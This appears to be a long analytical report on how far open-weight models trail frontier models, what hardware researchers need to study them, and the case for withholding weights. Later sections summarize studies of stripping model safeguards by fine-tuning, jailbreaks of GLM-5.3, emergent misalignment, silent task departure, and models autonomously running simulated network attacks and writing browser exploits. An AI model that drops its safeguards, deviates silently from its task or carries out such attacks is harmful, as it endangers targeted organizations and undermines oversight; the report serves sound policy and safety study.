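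Quantization to 8 bits usually reduces a model's quality only slightly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran an open-weight model at 8 bits for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and reproduced the developer's scores on two tests. But quantization can shrink a model only so far. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes a model four times smaller, and Moonshot already publishes most of Kimi K3 at about 4 bits. Even at one bit per parameter, which would probably ruin its answers, Kimi K3 would take up 350 gigabytes, the memory of eleven of the largest gaming graphics cards.

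Better training lets a new model of the same size do more. Among models with about 32 billion parameters in Epoch AI's data, the best score on GPQA Diamond rose from 47% in September 2024 to 74% ten months later. Some of that gain came from teaching models to reason at length before answering, which makes each answer slower. A developer can also improve an existing model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to post-training, the stage that follows pretraining.

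Newer chips can run the original model with no loss, but gaming cards gain memory slowly. Nvidia's top gaming card went from 24 gigabytes in late 2022 to 32 in early 2025. At that rate, a single card could hold Kimi K3 in about 30 years. Data center memory has grown much faster, so new chips help hosting companies and their customers more than people at home, who depend mainly on better small models.

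### The delay for one gaming card

To measure how far behind those small models are, Epoch AI first worked out how large a model fits on each card. A 4-bit model takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter, while working data takes up roughly 7 gigabytes of the card's memory and other software takes up 2. That leaves room for about 27 billion parameters on the older card and 40 billion on the newer one. Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best small open models and another to those of the frontier models, the most capable of their time, and measured how many months separated the lines.

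The average delay was 6.3 months on an index of several benchmarks, 7.3 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the delay in everyday use may be somewhat longer than most of these figures. The longer delay on LM Arena is consistent with that warning, though voters also reward style.

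The 40-billion limit assumes texts of 8,000 tokens. Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens on average, and their working data would take about 16 gigabytes. Unless that data is compressed, the newer card would have room for only about 25 billion parameters, too few for EXAONE 4.0.

Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement since August 2025, and Epoch AI's list of its work on open models contains no later one. A rough check is possible using scores published in May 2026 from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, scores 144.9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 142.0, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 147.3. This puts the delay for Qwen 3.5 Flash at 10 to 12 months. Its score is uncertain by several points, so the comparison can't show a trend, but it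 doesn't suggest that the delay has shrunk.

Size can make little difference to a model's score on such an index. In the same data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has 30 times as many parameters as Qwen 3.5 Flash, which came out a month later, but scores only 3.3 points higher.

### The delay for open models of any size

People who can rent a server or use a hosting company don't have to wait for a small model. Their delay is the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI put this gap at three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025. Most estimates for 2026 are longer, including CAISI (2026) on DeepSeek V4 Pro and, for computer security, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

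| Source | Open models tested | Abilities tested | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Computer security | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |

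Some of the variation comes from what counts as catching up. For each day from January to late May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest frontier model that was not clearly better. It recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This gives the four-month figure. The delay is six months if the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's.

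The choice of tests has a larger effect on the measured delay. Another method measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a benchmark and an open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview reached several such scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached them 4.3 months later. Across 17 benchmarks, this method gives a delay in 2026 of 4 to 6 months where the questions are public and 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers can train on public questions or similar tasks, even unintentionally. Private tests may overstate the delay, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty installation can lower the scores.

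DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice matters for a single model. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, it matched models released about two months earlier. CAISI, which had settled on its own benchmarks in advance, found a delay of eight months. It assumed that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)),

and estimated both quantities from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 came out 460 points above V4 Pro on the resulting scale, which makes its odds of solving a given task about 14 times higher. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, the two models were close, at 81% and 74%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 78% and 44%.

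In computer security, how far open models trail closed ones also depends on the length of the task. On 70 short tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a larger model, reached step 17 of the same attack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two best closed models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap less to missing knowledge than to poor reliability over long operations.

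Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 make the gap look smaller than Epoch AI's 6 to 7 months. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. But on ExploitBench, which requires turning flaws into working attacks, both American models scored higher even in Z.ai's results.

### Whether the delay is shrinking

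Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They measured how long these models took to match the closed model that began each era. Llama 3.1 405B overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, almost 17 months after OpenAI introduced it. Open-weight models matched the first reasoning model in 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, they matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 6 months.

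But closed developers have also sped up. By the same account, the average time between their new models fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Open-weight models took a little over two closed releases to catch up in the first two eras and about three in the latest. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the delay was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has been longer since. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their chosen tests, but they still prefer Fable for their own work.

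### Models that developers have not released

All of these delays run from one public release to another, so they leave out the time a developer keeps a model to itself. The full delay is

delay between releases + time the closed model was held back − time the open model was held back.

Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos internally 105 days before it put Fable 5 on general sale. An open-weight model that matched Fable 5 four months after the sale began would therefore arrive more than seven months after Anthropic had a similar model, though the early version may have been weaker. Developers of open models also hold theirs back, which shortens the full delay, but they often do so only briefly. Moonshot, for example, published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after introducing the model.

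CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much including a restricted model can widen the gap. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible steps toward a full attack, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, and 57% for the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed Mythos Preview by 36 percentage points, nearly twice its 20-point gap with GPT-5.5.

Developers have held models back before. Cloutier and colleagues point out that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, so longer safety testing can't by itself explain why recent delays look shorter. The delay between releases is still the right measure of when the public can run what paying customers use today, but it understates how long a developer has a new ability to itself.

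### Whether distillation can keep followers close

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Distillation is one way for companies that spend less to compensate, because they can learn from a model that another company paid to develop.

Distillation seems to help a great deal, and it needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Distilling R1 into the Qwen models cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by far more on MATH. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, although distillation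 was only one part of its training, so the whole saving can't be attributed to it.

Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Savings on one benchmark don't carry over to every ability, and student models may do well mainly on popular tests. Followers still need to run reinforcement learning, because copied answers can't fully replace practice at a wide range of tasks. They also need access to the teacher model, which a leading developer can keep private. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows the compute gap several-fold without closing it. It expects the difference in ability to change little over the next two or three years, or to grow if export controls and American companies' new data centers widen the compute gap.

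The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a more specific limit, that a model trained on another model's answers can't learn skills the other model refuses to demonstrate. An American official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so such a dataset would contain few examples of those skills. That could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but didn't gain full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20.

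The explanation is plausible for Kimi K3 but doesn't seem to hold for open models in general. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but four months behind in computer security. If blocked skills were the hardest to acquire, the security gap should have been the larger one. GLM-5.3 then improved at hacking through post-training alone, so a developer can apparently train these skills directly. Penalties for unauthorized distillation, which some officials have proposed, might therefore slow followers down without stopping them.

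### What may stay with large models

The best evidence for a lasting advantage of size concerns rare facts. To see whether newer models recall more at the same size, Li added the release date to the formula that relates recall to parameters:

score = α × log₁₀(N) + β + γ × (release date in months).

If models had come to store more knowledge per parameter over time, γ would be positive. Xiao and colleagues claimed in 2024 that the ability of the best models per parameter doubles about every 3.3 months, which would imply a γ of about +0.012 in this test. Li found a γ of −0.001 across 96 open-weight models, which is not statistically different from zero.

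Benjamin and Lawrence, who found serious errors in Li's estimates of closed models' sizes, could not overturn this result. They allowed for differences between developers and model families, removed the models Li had used to sort the questions, and tried both scoring methods. The estimate of γ stayed within 0.004 of zero every time. At a fixed parameter count, recall of rare facts therefore did not improve between 2023 and April 2026, while scores on MMLU, a broad exam, and HumanEval, a programming test, often rose sharply. Li's questions don't test the wider claim about ability, since a model can learn a better method of solving problems without storing many more facts.

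The loss from shrinking a model is large. A model one hundredth the size scores 29 percentage points lower on Li's original scoring and about 56 points lower on the corrected scoring. If each parameter holds 4 bits of knowledge, which is the upper estimate, a 30-billion-parameter model could hold 15 gigabytes of facts and Kimi K3 could hold about 1.4 terabytes.

Large models are therefore likely to keep an advantage in work that depends on obscure knowledge, such as answering questions about little-used software or languages with few speakers, or solving problems that require connecting two facts few people have written about. Very small models are also worse at difficult reasoning, as the AIME scores of the models distilled from R1 show. It is less certain that size gives an advantage in long hacking operations. Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, still goes off track in them,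 so more parameters are evidently not enough, and training may matter more.

A small model can look up some of the knowledge it lacks. The text of the English Wikipedia fits on a cheap memory stick, and a search engine covers far more. But the model has to detect that a fact is missing before it will search for it, and in Li's test the small models usually guessed.

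## Who can study a model that few can run

Most users can switch to a smaller model that gives similar answers, but a researcher who wants to know how Kimi K3 works, or why it fails, has to study Kimi K3 itself or show that results from a smaller model apply to it. The hardware needed depends on the kind of study. Asking a model questions requires only an internet connection and a small budget, while retraining it can take several racks of servers.

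### What each kind of study needs

Researchers can measure a model's mistakes, biases and refusals without published weights by sending it prompts through a paid interface. At Moonshot's price, ten million tokens of Kimi K3's answers cost $150.

Researchers study how a model arrives at an answer by examining its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces as it processes a text. They also change some of these numbers during a run to see how the answer changes. In an example from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), raising three neurons to a high value in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 made the model complete "The truth is the" with a word of opposite meaning, such as "lie". Commercial interfaces don't expose activations, so this work requires the weights to be loaded on a machine that can run the model.

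Changing the weights takes much more memory. Full fine-tuning continues the training of every weight, and Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, list what the chips must hold: the weights, their gradients (the direction in which to adjust each one) and the optimizer's records of earlier steps. In a common setup, each parameter takes 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages. A trillion-parameter model then needs

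10¹² parameters × 16 bytes = 16 terabytes,

plus room for activations. That is more than a GB200 rack holds, and would take fifteen H200 servers. By comparison, the files of Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, total 595 gigabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. It replaces a matrix W, with d rows and k columns, with W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns. The researcher trains only the r(d + k) numbers in B and A. If W is 7,168 by 2,048 and r is 32, that is about 295,000 numbers instead of 14.7 million, or 2%. At the same share, a trillion-parameter model would have 20 billion trainable numbers, which take 0.32 terabytes at 16 bytes each. With the frozen weights at about 4 bits, the total is roughly 0.9 terabytes,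 which one H200 server could hold with a little room for activations. However, a low-rank addition can't make every change that full fine-tuning can.

Tracing a behavior back to the training data requires the data as well. Storing it is fairly easy, since 15 trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. But finding a passage in the data doesn't prove that it caused the behavior. The most direct test is to retrain the model without that passage, which universities can do only with small models. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100 chips could train Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters, in 18 days.

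### What universities have

Khandelwal and colleagues also surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four chips for days at a time. Most (85%) had no budget for renting cloud computers, and 41% said their institution's cluster couldn't run one job across several servers, which rules out any model too large for a single server. The survey recruited people through social media and word of mouth, and most were PhD students, so they may not represent academic AI researchers in general.

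Larger studies point to similar numbers, however. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 first authors and found that most projects used one to eight chips. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) collected hardware details from papers at three leading conferences on language processing. Among the 2025 papers that gave a chip count, only 11.7% used nine or more. The median paper's equipment had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations a second, almost 14 times the 2020 figure but equal to only four A100s. These numbers include papers from companies, which reported more computing power than universities did. But papers can understate what their authors used. When Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' own accounts, 46% of the authors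 had used more chips than the paper stated and 15% had used fewer.

Four 80-gigabyte A100s have 320 gigabytes of memory, about half of what Kimi K2.5 needs and a fifth of what Kimi K3 needs. Resources also differ widely between universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that research spending in the best-funded American computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a year, while spending in departments near the bottom hardly changed.

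Academics with few chips can still do influential work. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers that used the most computing power accounted for 84% to 90% of all the computing power used, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. But citation counts leave out studies that nobody was able to attempt. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 papers on the inner workings of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on the MMLU exam, where guessing earns 25%, although much better open-weight models became available during that time. Small models are still common in this research. *MoEXViz* (2026) presents a tool for seeing how a mixture-of-experts model routes each token, and demonstrates it on models with at most 16 billion parameters.

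### Sharing one copy of a large model

Researchers can study a large model without each running their own copy. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University runs with funding from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), loads open-weight models and lets many scientists experiment on them. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop using a software library called NNsight, which converts it into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF. NDIF performs those operations at the chosen points while the model runs and returns only the results the researcher asked to keep. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, an experiment may take less than a second, so several people can share a loaded model. On an ordinary supercomputer, each group would have to reserve chips and load the model itself.

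NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one server with eight H200 chips and six smaller servers with four A40 chips each. The largest model NDIF offers is DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. NVIDIA says a single server with eight H200 chips can run it in full. In principle, the same server has enough memory for Kimi K2.5 but not for Kimi K3. NDIF is free, but users need an American affiliation or collaborator. Researchers elsewhere can use NNsight on their own hardware.

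Public computing programs usually give researchers time on machines and let them choose the model. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot program led by NSF, supported more than 600 research teams in its first two years, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. It also provides computing for NDIF. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a center to run a permanent version of the program. Allen and Taufer question whether the program will reach less wealthy institutions, because universities with the most research activity used about three-quarters of the computing time on national resources between 2014 and 2023.

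Some countries have far more shared capacity. A Swiss respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey mentioned plans to provide the country's universities with 10,000 H100 chips. Together, the chips would have 800 terabytes of memory, enough for about 500 copies of Kimi K3.

### Whether findings from small models carry over

If small models worked like large ones, researchers would need these facilities less. The best evidence that they do concerns basic mechanisms. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) trained the analysis on four sizes of Pythia model, following how a simple component that attends to the previous token developed during training. It developed very similarly in all four, though earlier and more strongly in the larger ones. But the largest had only 410 million parameters, and Kimi K3 is nearly 7,000 times bigger.

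*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared circuits in six models. A circuit is a group of components that carry out a task together. The type of attention a model used to relate tokens to one another predicted a circuit's structure better than the number of parameters did. In models with grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share part of their working data, one or two heads performed most of the circuit's function, and disabling them broke the circuit cleanly. This suggests that a small model is a good stand-in for a large one if the two have the same design, but not otherwise.

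Some results of safety training also seem to depend only slightly on model size. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models within several families and found that safety scores improved up to about 4 billion parameters and then leveled off. The training method mattered more than size.

Another safety result would have been easy to miss in small models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it express harmful aims in unrelated conversations. They used LoRA to train twelve open-weight models on insecure code, running each twice. Only two models showed the effect reliably, both with more than 200 billion parameters: Qwen3-235B and the standard version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion. Three others, including one with 30 billion, showed it in one run. A team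 that could run only small models might have concluded that open-weight models were almost immune. The threshold isn't fixed, however. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another study in which medical training data produced the effect in a 32-billion-parameter model.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measured how far safety training leads models to depart silently from their assigned task. The gap on safety topics was 12.7 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 44.3 for the 70-billion version, so a study of the smaller model alone would have detected the effect but greatly understated it. The direction of a trend can also vary by model family. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), larger Gemma models were safer than smaller ones, but larger Llama and Qwen models were less safe.

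There is also a mathematical reason to distrust trends measured on small models. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, models the effort needed to bring a model with N parameters to a fixed safety standard as

B(N) = a × N^α,

with a separate α for each risk. If the total effort is a sum of such terms, the terms with the highest α gradually take over, so the measured exponent rises with size. Suppose one problem grows with an exponent of 0.5 and another with 1.2, and they take equal effort at 100 billion parameters. The combined exponent would be about 0.53 at 1 billion parameters and 1.17 at 10 trillion. A researcher who extrapolated from the small models would expect safety work to grow more slowly than the model, when in fact it would eventually grow faster.

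Canale tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The computing needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (an exponent of −0.05), while for stated risky preferences the exponent was 0.48. Both exponents rose toward 1 among the larger models, as expected if the argument is right. But this was a pilot study of one training method, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

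Together, these studies support using small models to develop methods and hypotheses, then testing the important ones on large models. The testing may be hard even with enough hardware. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that models above 70 billion parameters have too many interacting components to analyze by hand, and that a given answer may depend on many of them.

### Landay's argument and the reply

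Landay also objects on scientific grounds to calling downloadable weights "open". He told Stanford HAI in August 2026 that researchers need the training code, the tools and the data, or at least an account of the data thorough enough to audit. Without these, he says, they can't study how a model's data shapes its cultural assumptions, or test new architectures at the scale where new behavior appears. He notes that mixture-of-experts routing and other major advances came from published research that outsiders could examine and build on. He wants universities to build and study leading systems themselves.

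He is right about the data, because researchers cannot reliably establish from Kimi K3's weights alone which documents gave it a particular belief. But publishing the data and code would not let most universities repeat the training of such a large model. Even Mistral Large 4, which has about a third of Kimi K3's total parameters and half its active ones, took very roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, by the estimate given earlier. Four A100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about 2,500 years for that. For models this large, open data would be useful mainly for searching and auditing. Researchers would have to run their retraining experiments on small models, and the results might not carry over to large ones.

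Researchers who have a model's weights can read and alter its activations, and retrain it in ways its developer never planned, so Landay goes too far when he says that without full openness they can only observe a finished system from the outside. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their open-weight models every five training steps and found that, where misalignment appeared, the models had by then learned 93% of the coding task on average. Stopping early could therefore prevent most of the harm. They reproduced the misalignment in OpenAI's closed GPT-4o but had no access to its intermediate versions, so they could only try a lower learning rate.

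Downloaded weights stay the same, so other scientists can repeat an experiment years later. By contrast, OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API after a few months. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own at Cornell, though he also works for Google DeepMind. A developer could in principle give researchers a closed model's activations, but it would decide which experiments to allow and for how long.

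### Studying Kimi K3

For a model as large as Kimi K3, the hardware requirements are roughly these, assuming the same 2% share for LoRA:

| Kind of study | Memory needed | Equipment | Do published weights make it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | None | A laptop | No, a paid interface is enough |
| Reading or altering activations | 1.6 terabytes | Two H200 servers | Yes |
| Training a small added part | 2.5 terabytes | Three H200 servers | Yes |
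| Full fine-tuning | 45 terabytes | Four GB200 racks | Yes, for those who can afford it |
| Tracing behavior to training data | Depends on the method | Disks to search the data, many racks to retrain | No, the data is missing |

Publishing the weights still helps researchers study activations and train small additions, even though few groups own the equipment. Renting two H200 servers costs about $8,000 a week at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. A funded project might afford that, but most of the researchers whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed had no cloud budget. Companies will do most of the full fine-tuning. Willison notes, for example, that the coding company Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further through a hosted platform.

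A shared facility can let many groups study a model that none of them could afford to run alone, and it would need little hardware compared with what developers use. NDIF would have enough memory to hold Kimi K3 if it added a second H200 server closely linked to its current one.

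## The case for withholding weights, and whether size weakens it

A researcher who can load Kimi K3's weights can study and retrain the model, and so can a criminal group. The argument for withholding the weights of a model has four premises:

1. A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them.
2. People who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards and use it without anyone watching.
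3. The model has abilities that could cause mass harm.
4. Publishing the weights makes that harm more likely than it would otherwise be.

The conclusion also follows only if the added harm outweighs the benefits of publishing. The last two premises are true of only some models, so the argument can't support a general ban on open weights.

Amodei took a similar position in a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that a ban would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he thought that open models potentially carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones, because developers can't easily apply guardrails to them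 or monitor their use, and can't withdraw them. He wanted mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models to measure the risk. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

### Recalling a published model

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that a developer can't take back weights it has released. Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer that keeps the weights can update its filters, cut off a customer or shut the model down, but loses these options once people have downloaded the model. In June, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, which Z.ai couldn't do with GLM-5.3 because its weights are public. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, expects that if the United States and Europe banned websites from hosting the smaller GLM-5.3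 Flash, copies would reappear on file-sharing sites. A model's size does little to prevent such copying, since Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes fit on one ordinary hard disk.

Recall would also help when a model misbehaves without an attacker. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A developer can correct such a fault in its own service, but people who downloaded the model keep the faulty version until they replace it.

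A developer that withholds a model's weights can publish them later, but it can't recall them once they're published, even if somebody discovers a dangerous ability a month afterward. Waiting is therefore most valuable when the developer doesn't yet know what its model can do and has a way to find out. Axios reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls and gave selected security partners access. But some uncertainty always remains. Zhang cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it's safe. If developers had to prove safety before publishing, they could publish nothing. Irreversibility is a reason to demand more evidence when the possible harm is greater, but it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to publish.

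### Removing safeguards and escaping notice

The evidence that people can remove safeguards is strong. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to remove the model's safeguards itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that after further training the model refused almost no unsafe requests and was as capable as before. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since the release, and that there are thousands of such versions of other advanced models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most attackers therefore don't need the skill or equipment to alter a model, because they can download an altered one.

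Some models have weak safeguards from the start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The same techniques never worked on the protected Claude models they tested. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But government testers at UK AISI and CAISI reported a similar weakness in Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting simulated attacks or trying to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws in other software.

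Monitoring is impossible only when people run a model on machines they control. A hosting company can inspect its customers' requests and refuse to serve them, whether or not the weights are public. Closed models have flaws in their safeguards too, as the trouble with Fable 5 in June suggests, but the developer can repair them for all users at once. A host of an open model that improves its own checks only drives attackers to another host or to private machines.

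### How much harm

Amodei's greatest worry about misuse is biology. He thinks a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped Covid vaccines to the public. He presented this as a hypothesis to test.

Public evidence on biology is limited. Most of OpenAI's tests for gpt-oss used harmless tasks as stand-ins for weapons work. The model answered written questions well but did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state program develop weapons of mass destruction, which is weaker than evidence that the model would help.

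For computer attacks, testers can measure the dangerous ability more directly. Kimi K3 made it all the way through UK AISI and CAISI's simulated company network once, and they concluded that it can attack small, poorly defended organizations on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, more than any other openly available model the company had tested. Attacks like these can ruin a business, but to cause mass harm, attackers would have to repeat them on a large scale or reach something like a power grid or a hospital network, which the tests did not cover.

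### What a release adds

The fourth premise is about marginal risk, which compares two futures:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not.

The second term is hard to estimate. It includes what attackers can already do with other open models, with closed models whose safeguards they have evaded, and without AI. It should also include what they could do with models that other developers will publish soon. Zhang points out that two evaluators can reach different answers for the same model if they use different baselines.

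OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most thorough public attempt to measure the risk before a release. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical experts and at least a million dollars for computing but could not train a similar model from scratch. They played this attacker by training gpt-oss further in biology and computer security, using OpenAI's best internal methods. Then they compared the resulting models with OpenAI's closed model o3 and the best open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

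In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a nonprofit, ran four more tests and found that the model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. In computer security, the extra training made little difference. The model scored below o3 on every test and completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. It usually failed because it managed time badly, mishandled its tools or stopped too early, and training on security puzzles did not fix these general weaknesses.

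OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help with creating known threats. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss also stayed below the threshold, even after the hostile training. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method for the biology and security tests but did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

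The study could be wrong in either direction. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same extra training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But they used small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model. The result also applies only to models of that time. A year later, GLM-5.3 completed multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests.

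Size strengthens the case for caution in one respect, because outsiders would find it much harder to do a similar study of a very large model. Retraining all of Kimi K3's weights takes about 45 terabytes of memory, so few groups other than Moonshot could check what a well-funded attacker might turn the model into.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps changing and decided to release it without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Withholding gpt-oss might therefore have delayed attackers by only those few weeks, which supports OpenAI's decision to publish. But every developer can reason in the same way. If each of ten releases raised an attacker's chance of success by three percentage points over the model before it, each developer could truthfully say that it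 had added little, yet together they would have added 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

### Exploits for about $1,000

Software projects often publish the code that repairs a security flaw before most users receive the update, and attackers can study the repair to learn about the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, published in October 2026, Ament, Edelman and Barry of Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with the Firefox browser before its users were protected. They imitated an attacker with little skill and gave the model only the information that was public when each version came out.

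GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, visiting a web page would have been enough to let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attack took 12. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired after Ament and colleagues reported it.

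The full research cost more than $100,000, or about $17,000 for each version. A first-time attacker would probably pay between the two figures, because part of the money went to building a realistic test environment. Attempts on Google Chrome failed after similar spending. Ament and colleagues don't claim that open-weight models favor attackers overall, and urge software companies to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

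How much marginal risk the experiment demonstrates depends on which models GLM-5.3 is compared with. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview work from 18 Firefox fixes, and it built eight working exploits, so GLM-5.3 added little that was new compared with all existing models. But only selected organizations had access to Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may have added a great deal to what ordinary attackers could do with the models available to them.

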